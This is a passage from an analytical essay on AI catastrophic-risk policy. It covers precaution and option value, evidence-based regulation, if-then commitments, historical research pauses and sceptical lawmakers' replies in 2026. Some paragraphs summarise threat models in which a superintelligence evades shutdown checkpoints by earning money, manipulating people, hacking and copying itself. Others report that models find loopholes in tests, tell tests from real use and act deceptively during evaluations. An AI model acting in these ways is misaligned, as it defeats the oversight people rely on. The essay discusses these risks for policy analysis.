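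In the AI case, treating 1% as 100% multiplies the value of a precaution by a hundred. The doctrine also makes it impossible to set priorities, because a 1% danger and a 90% danger would get the same response. If there is a 1% chance that unrestricted AI ends in catastrophe and a 1% chance that restricting it does, a government following the doctrine would have to treat both as certain.

Price's principle doesn't lead to this result as long as it lowers only the bar for investigating a danger. It is misused when someone relies on the low bar to get a risk considered and then argues as if the worst case had been established. People easily round probabilities in both directions, as Lina Khan's 15% and a sceptic's "basically zero" show, and a person who treats a 1% risk as zero makes the same kind of mistake as Cheney.

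## Act now or wait for evidence?

A danger can be serious enough to justify a precaution without justifying it now. If people will know more later and can still act then, waiting lets them skip the precaution when the danger turns out not to be real. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

Suppose a precaution costs 10 today and removes a 2% chance of losing 1,000. The expected loss is 20, so the precaution is better than never acting. But suppose we can also wait. If the danger is real, a warning comes in time with probability *w*, and late action then costs 40 and works completely. If no warning comes, we lose the whole 1,000. If the danger isn't real, waiting costs nothing. The average cost of waiting is

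0.02 × [40*w* + 1,000(1 − *w*)] = 20 − 19.2*w*.

This is less than 10 only if *w* is above about 0.52. If *w* is 0.8, waiting costs 4.64 on average, so being able to wait is worth 5.36. If *w* is 0.3, waiting costs 14.24 on average, so we should act now. Late action costs four times as much as early action, but we take it only if the danger is real, which happens at most one time in fifty.

Changing one figure at a time shows what the answer depends on:

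| Change to the example | Waiting is better if *w* is above |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.52 |
| Acting now costs 5 instead of 10 | 0.78 |
| The chance of the danger is 10% instead of 2% | 0.94 |
| The loss is 10,000 instead of 1,000 | 0.95 |
| Late action costs 400 instead of 40 | 0.83 |
| One harmless case in 20 also leads to late action | 0.62 |
| Late action prevents only half the loss | Waiting is never better |
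| Acting now removes only half the risk | 0 |

Whether late action works matters more than how much it costs. If it costs ten times as much, waiting can still make sense when warnings are reliable, but if it prevents only half the loss, even a guaranteed warning doesn't justify waiting. The last row gives the strongest case for waiting. If we know so little today that half of our effort would go into the wrong precautions, any chance of a timely warning makes waiting better.

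### Irreversibility and the Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the technology policy scholar David Collingridge explained why the last two rows are both realistic. While a technology is new and easy to change, nobody can predict its effects well. By the time the effects are clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now known as the Collingridge dilemma.

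Some steps in AI development are impossible to reverse. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, cannot recall them. Extinction is the most extreme irreversible outcome. But precautions can be hard to reverse too. Companies that have paid to comply with a rule may defend it because it keeps out competitors, and a delay is irreversible for anyone who dies of a disease that AI would have cured. Option value therefore favours whichever choice is easier to undo, whether or not that is waiting. Postponing a model's release by six months keeps more options open than publishing its weights or banning it permanently.

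### The checkpoints argument

Many sceptics think a timely warning is very likely, because a dangerous AI could not appear without people making a series of decisions that they could make differently. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this "checkpoints for intervention" argument from articles and interviews:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after its development had passed several distinct checkpoints.
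2. These include building it at all, giving up control of the resources it needs, fully automating the economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and being able to shut it down if it becomes a threat.
3. At every checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.

Therefore, people can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions at these points.

The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful, malevolent, tamperproof computer is "don't build one". Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in the magazine *Noema* in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy and computer chips, so it would have a reason to keep us alive until machines ran the whole economy. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, asked whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential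 risk, though mainly because people might misuse it.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that there will be checkpoints but doubt that people could use most of them. Four of the five come after the superintelligence exists. By then it might earn its own money on financial markets, manipulate people into helping it, hack into weapons systems, and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to switch it off. They find the other checkpoint, the decision whether to build it, more promising. But developers would have to recognise in advance that a system was dangerous, even though new abilities often surprise them, and then all of them would have to hold back. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Swoboda and colleagues note that no leading AI company joined the pause.

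Their objection to the later checkpoints is partly true by definition, since people would struggle to outwit anything that counts as a superintelligence. It applies less to weaker systems. An AI that was excellent at hacking but poor at long-term planning might well try something harmful, fail and alert everyone. How many such warnings people get depends heavily on how long AI stays at that intermediate level. The failed pause is also weak evidence of how companies would act in a real emergency, since those that ignored the letter may have thought, correctly, that the next models would not be catastrophic.

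A more serious problem is that the conclusion is only that people *can* intervene, while someone deciding whether to wait needs to know how likely they are to do so. A long list of checkpoints is reassuring only if failures at them would have different causes. If people have a 50% chance of intervening at each of five independent checkpoints, the chance that they intervene at least once is 97%. If the same commercial pressure determines the outcome at all five, the chance is still 50%. In the original example, 97% is easily enough to justify waiting, but 50% is slightly too low.

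### The evidence dilemma

After the Bletchley summit, governments asked a group of experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio to summarise what scientists know about AI risk. Their *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes an "evidence dilemma" that closely resembles Collingridge's. Precautions based on limited evidence may be ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared, or make it impossible to reduce the risk if AI suddenly becomes much more capable. This difficulty affected the report itself. After the experts had finished writing, OpenAI announced results for o3, which did far better than its predecessors on some of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a note asking readers to keep these results in mind when reading the risk assessments.

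In the 2026 edition, published in February, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. By May, Mythos had reached 3.1 hours on a similar measure. The 2026 edition also says that tests have become less trustworthy because models more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Faster progress lowers *w* by leaving less time between a warning and a disaster, and unreliable tests lower it by making a warning less likely.

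Neither edition recommends particular policies. Google DeepMind's research plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the possible harm is severe, but accepts that precautions based on little evidence are more likely to backfire. It therefore proposes working on some risks now and postponing work on others until more is known about the abilities that would make them dangerous.

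People who want evidence first are more worried about acting too early. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models, and said the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. The investor Martin Casado thinks governments should keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond that of ordinary computers. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers asked for strong evidence of a risk only for policies that are "highly committal".

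Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, collect these statements and reply that the available evidence is biased, because researchers study what is easy to measure and companies decide what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because a court might later read about them. A government that waits for evidence may therefore be depending on people who have good reasons not to produce it.

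Casper and colleagues also compare today's calls for evidence with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' efforts to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking "unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". By then there was already strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and the industry was denying it. There is no comparable body of evidence that AI will escape human control, which weakens the comparison. Casper and colleagues also chose cases in which the danger turned out to be real, and a fair test would include false alarms.

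Casper and colleagues draw a useful distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do, as a ban on a food ingredient does. Process regulation limits how they do it, as a requirement for nutrition labels does. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules immediately, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they judged that the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15, while Britain and the United States had each adopted only one, a government institute that studies AI risk.

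Developers might object that these measures are too burdensome, or that they will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest companies have already promised to take the most demanding of them. That is less convincing for smaller companies, and Casper and colleagues call the cost of registration "practically negligible" without estimating it. They also answer, more convincingly, that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded people. Bommasani and his co-authors also call for a registry and incident reporting, though they don't specify what regulators should do. The two sides are therefore much closer on gathering evidence than on restricting what companies may build.

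### Two models of learning

In the waiting example, the chance of a warning is fixed. Economists have also studied how quickly society should adopt a technology while still learning whether it is dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume a 20% chance that AI will eventually cause a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Each year without a disaster lowers that probability, to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. If the disaster does happen, half of the industries using AI cannot stop using it, and the damage continues.

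The best policy in this model is to adopt AI first in the industries where a disaster would do the least harm, then expand as confidence grows. Adoption should take about 40 years to reach every industry if AI raises economic growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. A more useful technology should spread more slowly because it would also do more damage if it went wrong. Faster growth also means more of the benefits lie in the distant future, so a delay now loses a smaller share of them. Companies left to themselves would move too fast because they would bear only part of the damage.

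The 60-year figure depends heavily on how fast damage is assumed to grow. The model discounts the future at 4% a year, so permanent damage counts for 500 times its first-year amount if it grows by 3.8% a year, but only about 71 times if it grows by 2.6%. Acemoglu and Lensman call their paper a first attempt and ask readers to interpret it with caution. The paper is also about how widely industries use AI. A single company's system could cause a catastrophe even if no other industry had adopted AI, and slower adoption elsewhere would do little to prevent that.

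The model also assumes that society learns just as quickly whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that the advice can reverse if harms appear only through use. Suppose a new AI system brings benefits worth 1 a year, has a 30% chance of being dangerous, and does damage worth 4 a year if it is. Using it for one year loses 0.2 on average, so without learning we should reject it. But if a year of full use would reveal whether it is dangerous, and we could then stop, a 70% chance of gaining another 1 in the second year raises the two-year total to a gain of 0.5 on average. Here, someone who expects the system to do more harm than good should still try it. Gans finds that if people can't stop using the technology, optimists should slow down to learn more, while pessimists may have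 reason to start on a small scale.

Which model fits depends on the harm. People discover most problems with scams, misinformation and lost jobs by seeing what happens, and they can correct many of them afterwards. Gans is mainly concerned with harms of this sort. Nobody can learn about human extinction that way, because nobody would survive to use the lesson. Using AI can at best reveal the danger through smaller incidents. Laboratory tests are unreliable, which is a good reason to want some real-world experience, but this supports a limited release with close monitoring better than rapid adoption everywhere.

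### Three compromises

Governments can do something between full precaution and doing nothing. In the waiting example, *w* is the probability that a warning comes in time multiplied by the probability that people then act on it. If these are 80% and 60%, *w* is 48%, a little too low to justify waiting.

Paying for monitoring makes a timely warning more likely. Suppose monitoring costs 2 and raises *w* from 40% to 80%. Monitoring and waiting then cost 6.64 on average, compared with 10 for acting now and 12.32 for waiting without monitoring. But the money is wasted if no result would change what anyone does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers, recommends that governments set up this kind of monitoring through reporting by leading developers.

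Triggered commitments are meant to make action more likely once the warning comes. A company or government commits in advance to specified safeguards if a model shows a certain ability. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a model that could spread expertise in weapons of mass destruction. Models without that ability would not need the expensive safeguards. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) proposes six abilities that could serve as triggers.

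By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published or updated frameworks for managing risks as their models improve, and many of these contain such triggers. There is some evidence that the triggers work. During 2025, several companies added safeguards before releasing new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. But Bengio and colleagues also found that the frameworks seldom state in numbers how much risk is acceptable, and that outsiders have rarely checked whether companies follow them.

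A commitment to stop is much harder for a company to keep than a commitment to add safeguards, which still lets it sell its product. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) presented the new policy as a way to keep what had worked and increase transparency. The news site Firstpost reported that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. A voluntary promise to stop becomes more expensive to keep as the models become more valuable, which is also when it is most likely to matter. A law that bound every competitor would reduce this problem, at least within one country.

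The LessWrong post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* makes a related argument that AI companies should pause now. Someone writing a trigger in 2020 might have called for a pause if AI appeared to deceive people or pretended to share their goals. Models have since done things like this in tests, and companies have carried on. It is easy to choose a trigger in hindsight, and a rule written in 2020 might have been a bad one. But the argument shows why a trigger needs a precise test and someone with the authority to enforce it. Otherwise, people can decide each time that the latest warning isn't the one they meant.

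The remaining compromise is to adopt measures that are worth having whether the risk is high or low, such as better protection for power grids and hospitals against cyberattack. These don't depend on a warning, and they can make it safer to wait for one. In the waiting example, if such measures cut the possible loss from 1,000 to 700, waiting is the better choice when *w* is above 0.30, rather than above 0.52. These measures are most useful against disasters that people could survive, and stronger power grids would do little about an AI that had already taken control of them.

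### Szilard and the secret of fission

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realised that a chain reaction, in which neutrons from one split atom went on to split others, could release enormous energy. He didn't know which element would work, but he patented the idea and in 1936 assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms split when struck by neutrons. Szilard then urged other physicists to stop publishing on the subject in case their results helped Germany build a bomb.

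At that point, nobody knew whether splitting uranium released enough neutrons to keep a reaction going. Enrico Fermi called it a remote possibility, by which he meant about 10%. By Szilard's account, their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". In March 1939, experiments in New York and Paris showed that a chain reaction was plausible. The New York physicists agreed to delay publication, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused and published its results that spring. Within weeks, scientists in Germany told their government about the military possibilities.

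A single refusal defeated the first attempt at secrecy, but secrecy worked better from 1940, when the war had started and American journals began withholding papers on fission. Fermi had found that graphite could be used in a reactor, and Szilard persuaded him not to publish the measurement. German physicists tested impure graphite, decided that it was unsuitable and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. The secrecy may have slowed Germany somewhat, but historians disagree about how much it mattered, because Germany never put enough resources into a bomb to be close to building one. Szilard's efforts also did not prevent nuclear weapons. He drafted the letter that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939, which helped start the American programme.

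### The Asilomar pause

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that bacteria given tumour-virus genes or new antibiotic resistance might escape from a laboratory and spread. The experiments had not harmed anyone, and nobody could say how likely an accident was. As far as anyone knows, scientists respected the pause.

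The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975 around 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its estimated danger. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside them. A few experiments remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed rules in 1976 and began relaxing them a few years later, as further research suggested the risks were smaller than feared.

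No known epidemic has come from this research, but that doesn't show the precautions worked, because there might have been none without them either. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later came to regard the pause as a mistake. But the pause was short, and the rules that followed became looser as evidence arrived. Even if the danger was never real, the false alarm did only modest harm. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, and the Soviet Union went on to use genetic engineering in a secret weapons programme.

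Biologists were able to agree to stop partly because many of them depended on the same public funders, and a few months' delay would not have ruined anyone's business. AI has some of the same advantages. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, as Bengio and colleagues note, so only a small number of developers would have to agree. But those developers are commercial rivals, some in countries that distrust each other, and any of them could refuse, as Joliot did.

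## What sceptical policymakers say against the argument

Politicians who oppose early action seldom go through the argument step by step, but they dispute some part of it in each reply. Most of the American replies date from September 2026. That month, Anthropic employees warned that AI could kill everyone within years, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development after their companies' models broke into outside organisations' computers. The British replies come mainly from the House of Lords, Parliament's unelected upper chamber, in January and February 2026.

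| Reply | What it disputes |
|---|---|
| The danger is a hoax | That a route to catastrophe exists and has a non-negligible probability |
| The warners have selfish motives | The testimony for that probability |
| Extreme predictions aren't credible | The same testimony |
| Restraint would help China | That acting would lower the risk |
| Legislators know too little | That their action would lower the risk |
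| Gather evidence first | That the time to act is now |
| The subject distracts from present harms | That this is the best use of attention and money |
| Citizens can't examine the reasons | That expected value is enough to justify coercion |

None of these critics denies that human extinction would be an enormous loss. Only the last reply is an objection to expected-value reasoning itself. Someone could make any of the other replies and still choose by expected value, using different probabilities or costs.

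### Trump's "hoax"

On 14 September 2026, President Donald Trump wrote on social media that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX". He added that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). The same day, he phoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, during a conference interview and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over" (Basu, *I am the Hoax Buster*, 2026).

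Trump gave no technical reason to think that AI will stay under control, but others have. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that even Bengio's 2026 report found that current systems can't make humanity lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown. In the Lords on 29 January 2026, Lord Tarassenko summarised LeCun's view that language is only a small part of intelligence, so superintelligence is a long way off and won't come from language models (Hansard, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, 2026). If LeCun is right, the chain stops at an early step for as long as companies rely on those models.

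But the argument for early action is about future systems. The limits of today's systems are a reason to expect more time, but they don't justify a probability close to zero. On the earlier figures, spending $10 billion on safety research over a decade is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of everyone dying by 3 in a million. Someone who rejects even that because they think the danger is unreal has to be almost certain that LeCun, or someone like him, is right. The word "hoax" also implies deceit, but whether a warning is sincere is a separate question from whether it is correct.

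Trump's other statements suggest that he does see something to guard against. He said his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, and the government had temporarily banned one of its more advanced models. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chairs the House AI task force, thought Trump was attacking excessive regulation rather than all oversight. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) reports that more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they take the risks seriously. If Obernolte is right, Trump mainly objects to the harm restrictions would do, and his argument about China is a better guide to his position than the word "hoax".

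### The warners' motives

Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said the companies' appeals looked like "rent-seeking", which means using political influence to gain money at other people's expense instead of producing something they want to buy. Cruz thinks the largest companies want rules that would lock in their dominance and keep out new competitors. Senator Rick Scott said that when he was governor of Florida, businesses often asked him to regulate them, and that this meant "I don't want any competition". Senator Ted Budd asked whether the companies were creating demand for security products they would later sell. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reports all three remarks.

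Representative Brad Knott told Fox News that he distrusts large companies that want to "leverage big government to suppress competition" (Prior, 2026, *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings*). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, blames the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". In October 2025, he had accused Anthropic on X of pursuing a "regulatory capture" strategy based on fear-mongering. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it.

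A speaker's interests matter when we have to take their word for something. Suppose you put the chance of a serious danger at 5%, and a company announces that the danger is real. If the company would say this 90% of the time when there is a danger and 30% of the time when there isn't, because warnings are good for business, your estimate should rise to about 14%. If it would say so 90% of the time in either case, your estimate should stay at 5%. It shouldn't fall below 5%, because a motive to exaggerate isn't evidence of safety.

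A warning is stronger evidence if the person giving it loses something by giving it. Jacob Coxon, whose post started the alarm in September, had resigned from Anthropic after four months and given up his shares. If someone in his position would speak out 30% of the time when there is a danger and 3% of the time when there isn't, a 5% estimate of the danger should rise to about 34%. These figures are invented and probably overstate the rise. Giving up his shares is good evidence that Coxon is sincere, but people who work together can sincerely share a mistake, so ten resignations from one company would not be ten independent pieces of evidence.

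A speaker's interests mostly don't matter when we can check the claim ourselves. Carlsmith's six steps are equally strong or weak whoever wrote them. Price says that decision-makers should disregard attacks on the motives of people who give warnings, unless the attacks bear on whether the advice is credible. He adds that the attackers may have interests too. Huang, who calls the risks overblown, sells chips, and companies would buy fewer of them if AI development slowed.

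Trump and Cruz also disagree about how regulation would affect the companies. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", whereas Cruz thinks regulation would protect them. Both outcomes are possible, since a light rule might protect a company that a strict one would ruin, but the suspicion that companies want regulation for profit applies only to light rules. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, thinks the companies' warnings deserve attention because they are unusual. He told Fox News (*AI safety scare sparks Cap Hill fight over guardrails*, 2026) that Americans don't normally hear businesses express concern about their own products.

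Cruz's charge is more useful for judging a particular bill than for judging the danger. An expensive mandatory licence for every developer would protect the largest companies even if the danger were real. A testing rule for only the most advanced models would mainly burden the companies asking for regulation, so it would be a poor way to keep out start-ups. It might still discourage a new rival from trying to catch up with the leaders.

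Some sceptics also say that the executives don't act as if they believe what they say. Representative Troy Downing, who founded an internet company, said that any of them "has the possibility of stopping it in their own shops". Scott said that people with families shouldn't build something that is going to kill them. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) made the same point as *Nature*'s critics of doomsday talk. Published after AI scientists and chief executives signed a statement calling the risk of extinction a global priority, it argued that industry leaders who thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should have shut down their data centres and handed everything over to governments.

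The executives can answer that a company that stops alone loses its influence while its rivals continue the dangerous work. A fishing company can consistently ask for a quota on everyone's catch while it keeps fishing. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined it. This reply answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't fully excuse the companies, because each of them speeds up the race for the others. Even if the executives were hypocrites, the systems they build would be no safer. Downing's argument also doesn't apply to academics and former employees, who have no company to stop.

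### Predictions that sound too extreme

Coxon wrote that AI "could kill us all" before the end of the decade, and that its developers sincerely believe this. The senior Democrat on one House committee, speaking anonymously, responded, "I think he's wrong", and said that people who make "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their own credibility (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*).

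Discounting warnings that a catastrophe is a few years away is a sensible rule of thumb for legislators who meet lobbyists all day. Most such warnings turn out to be wrong, and legislators can't investigate all of them. People who predict a catastrophe by 2030 also take a risk, because if it doesn't happen, the public may stop listening to more careful warnings about 2050.

However, Coxon said that AI *could* kill everyone, which is compatible with a probability of 5%. A listener who hears "could" as "will" is rejecting a claim Coxon didn't make. Even if the lawmaker thinks only one such warning in a hundred is right, a 1% chance of a loss this large is enough to justify an inquiry. The lawmaker seems to agree, having told Solender that Congress needs to understand AI better and that a special committee should study it.

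There is some evidence that talk of extinction is politically ineffective. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk performed worst of all the themes. Messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raised concern more. An advocate might reasonably lead with those subjects, but the result is about persuasion and doesn't show whether warnings of extinction are true.

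### The race with China

Trump says that only China is happy about the campaign against AI and data centres. Senator Tim Sheehy told Fox News that some guardrails were reasonable but that if America slows down, "China will win". Budd also opposes slowing down because China isn't doing so, although he wants companies to put their engineering effort into safety. Someone can accept every premise about the danger and still oppose slowing down if they believe that restraint by one side would fail to reduce the risk or would increase it.

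Lord Markham, a Conservative, made the fullest version of the argument in the Lords on 29 January. He accepted that knowledgeable people put the risk at around 10%, which he called "pretty significant". But he noted that North Korea acquired nuclear weapons even though they require huge facilities that other countries can see. He argued that superintelligent AI would need fewer resources and be easier to hide, and that whoever builds it first will probably win everything. He was therefore more worried about North Korea or al-Qaeda building it first than about the West doing so, and he opposed "a one-sided moratorium".

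Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, the Labour peer who had called the debate, asked for an international moratorium. He cited the nuclear treaty of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which more than 98% of countries have ratified. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, added the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. These precedents are encouraging but not very close, because a country that secretly keeps making ozone-destroying gases gains little, while Markham expects the winner of an AI race to gain everything. Markham's own comparison also has a weakness, because building a leading model is so expensive that al-Qaeda is not a plausible competitor at present. An agreement would mostly need to bind the United States and China.

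Even if China refused to slow down, it would not follow that America should race. Suppose American developers have an 80% chance of building superintelligence first, and that their system would then have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose slowing down would cut this to 5% but double China's chance of being first from 20% to 40%. If a Chinese system would also have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is

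- 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 10% = 10% if America races, and
- 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 10% = 7% if it slows down.

On these invented figures, racing is safer only if a Chinese system would have more than a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe.

Many people who make this argument also worry that China will keep control of its AI and dominate the world. In the example, slowing down makes that outcome 18 percentage points more likely and catastrophe 3 points less likely. Racing is therefore better if Chinese dominance would be more than a sixth as bad as catastrophe. Some Americans will think it would be, but most people who count the interests of future generations will disagree unless they expect that dominance to be permanent and very harmful.

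The argument is much weaker against modest measures. If American companies are several months ahead, a test that delays each release by three weeks won't erase their lead. Sheehy's guardrails and Budd's safety engineering are precautions, so neither senator opposes early action altogether.

### What legislators don't know

Representative Jimmy Patronis told Fox News that AI needs oversight and a kill switch, but that it is a mistake to think Congress has the expertise to direct an emerging technology. When asked whether Congress should act before the end of the year, Representative Ralph Norman said, "It's too complex a subject."

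Sceptical policymakers have a point, because an ill-informed rule can do harm. Legislators might require a safeguard that doesn't work, which would create false confidence, or write a technical definition that is out of date by the time it becomes law.

Lawmakers can regulate a technology they don't fully understand by delegating the work to experts. Congress does this with aircraft, which it regulates through an agency that employs engineers. Representatives Mike Lawler and Josh Gottheimer have proposed something similar for AI agents, programs that act on their own. Under their bill, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would write standards to help organisations identify, monitor and cut off the agents on their networks. Lawmakers who don't understand AI also have little basis for confidence that existing rules are good enough, and more reason to hire experts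 and require companies to share information.

Patronis would rather repeal Section 230, a law that shields technology companies from liability for what other people post. Liability helps legislators who lack expertise, because courts can judge a harm after it happens and nobody has to predict it. The fear of lawsuits can also make companies careful. But a company can't pay more than it owns, and no lawsuit would be possible after human extinction. Repealing Section 230 would also do little about an AI system that escapes its developer, because the law mainly concerns content posted by others.

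### Britain's policy of gathering evidence

British ministers acknowledge the danger but stress the need for evidence. In December 2025 Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a junior technology minister, wrote that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" and that the role of the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was "to build an evidence base on these risks" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). On 8 January 2026 Lord Leong, speaking for the government, told peers that without a shared scientific understanding of AI "we risk underreacting to threats or overcorrecting against innovation" (Hansard, via Parallel Parliament).

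Three weeks later, Hunt asked what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. Lloyd did not use the word "moratorium" in her reply. She said that nobody could be sure how AI would develop over the next five, ten or twenty years. She added that the institute had tested more than 30 models, that companies had used its findings to strengthen their safeguards, and that it was supporting a £15 million programme of research on keeping AI under control. She said she was "unable to speculate on any further legislation".

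Lloyd ended by citing the government's ambition for Britain to be a world leader in developing and using AI, and said, "This is the way that will keep us safest of all." Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, read this as dismissing Hunt's proposal. On 3 February, Baroness Berger asked when regulation would come, and Leong answered, "We will legislate where necessary, but we will do so carefully" (Parallel Parliament).

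The ministers' position is reasonable for a country in Britain's situation. American companies build most of the leading models, as Leong pointed out, so a British ban would bind few of the leading developers. But testing can improve models wherever they come from. Several peers who shared Hunt's fears also doubted his remedy. Tarassenko thought a moratorium "would be unenforceable". Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, called one highly desirable but didn't think it possible in the short term, because she expected the United States under Trump to obstruct it.

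Gathering evidence helps only if the government can get it and will act on it, and there is reason to doubt both. Tarassenko noted that the institute relies on voluntary agreements with the companies, and asked ministers to consult on giving it the legal power to test the companies' models. Leong said in February that the institute tests models against "clear red lines", including the ability to copy themselves and to deceive people, but he didn't say what the government would do if a model crossed one. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, and in January 2026 Clement-Jones complained that ministers had published neither a consultation nor a bill.

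The government also prefers to regulate AI at the point of use, so that a medical regulator, for example, deals with medical AI. Clement-Jones asked Leong whether this gave "a free pass to general AI developers". Leong replied that ministers were still working out at which level to regulate. The approach suits a faulty diagnostic tool, but regulators of use would have no role yet if a system escaped during its developer's tests.

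Lloyd's last point, that competitiveness is the safest course, applies to some dangers but not others. A strong AI industry could make Britain less dependent on foreign suppliers and better able to defend its networks. But it would give little protection against a system that escaped human control in California. To reduce that danger, Britain would need influence over how other countries develop AI, and its testing institute may provide more of that influence than its start-ups.

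On 26 January, Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a Conservative, proposed a commission as a way to act before the evidence is complete. It would be similar to the committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock that the government asked in 1982 to consider the ethics of research on human embryos. That committee proposed that scientists should not keep embryos alive for more than 14 days. At the time, they could do so for only about two days, and the rule has lasted for 40 years. Harding argued that the AI Security Institute asks what models *can* do, and that somebody also needs to ask what they *should* do. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records that the minister answered her proposal by describing the institute's research.

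Harding's example shows that a country can set a limit before anyone is able to cross it, but it was an unusually easy case. A 14-day limit is simple to measure, while experts disagree about what superintelligence is. The limit also barely restricted researchers for decades, because they had no way to reach it. An equivalent limit on AI would stop companies from doing what they are already spending enormous sums to do. That makes agreement harder to reach, and it is likely to get harder each year.

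### Distraction from present harms

Some critics think talk of extinction is harmful whether or not the danger is real. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a 2023 editorial in Nature, argued that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build it, which "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". It also objected that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who was then an executive at Meta, also wanted full attention on current problems.

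Swoboda and colleagues turned this objection into a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy while they promote self-regulation, allows companies to steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second premise is that these effects distract people from the harm AI does today.

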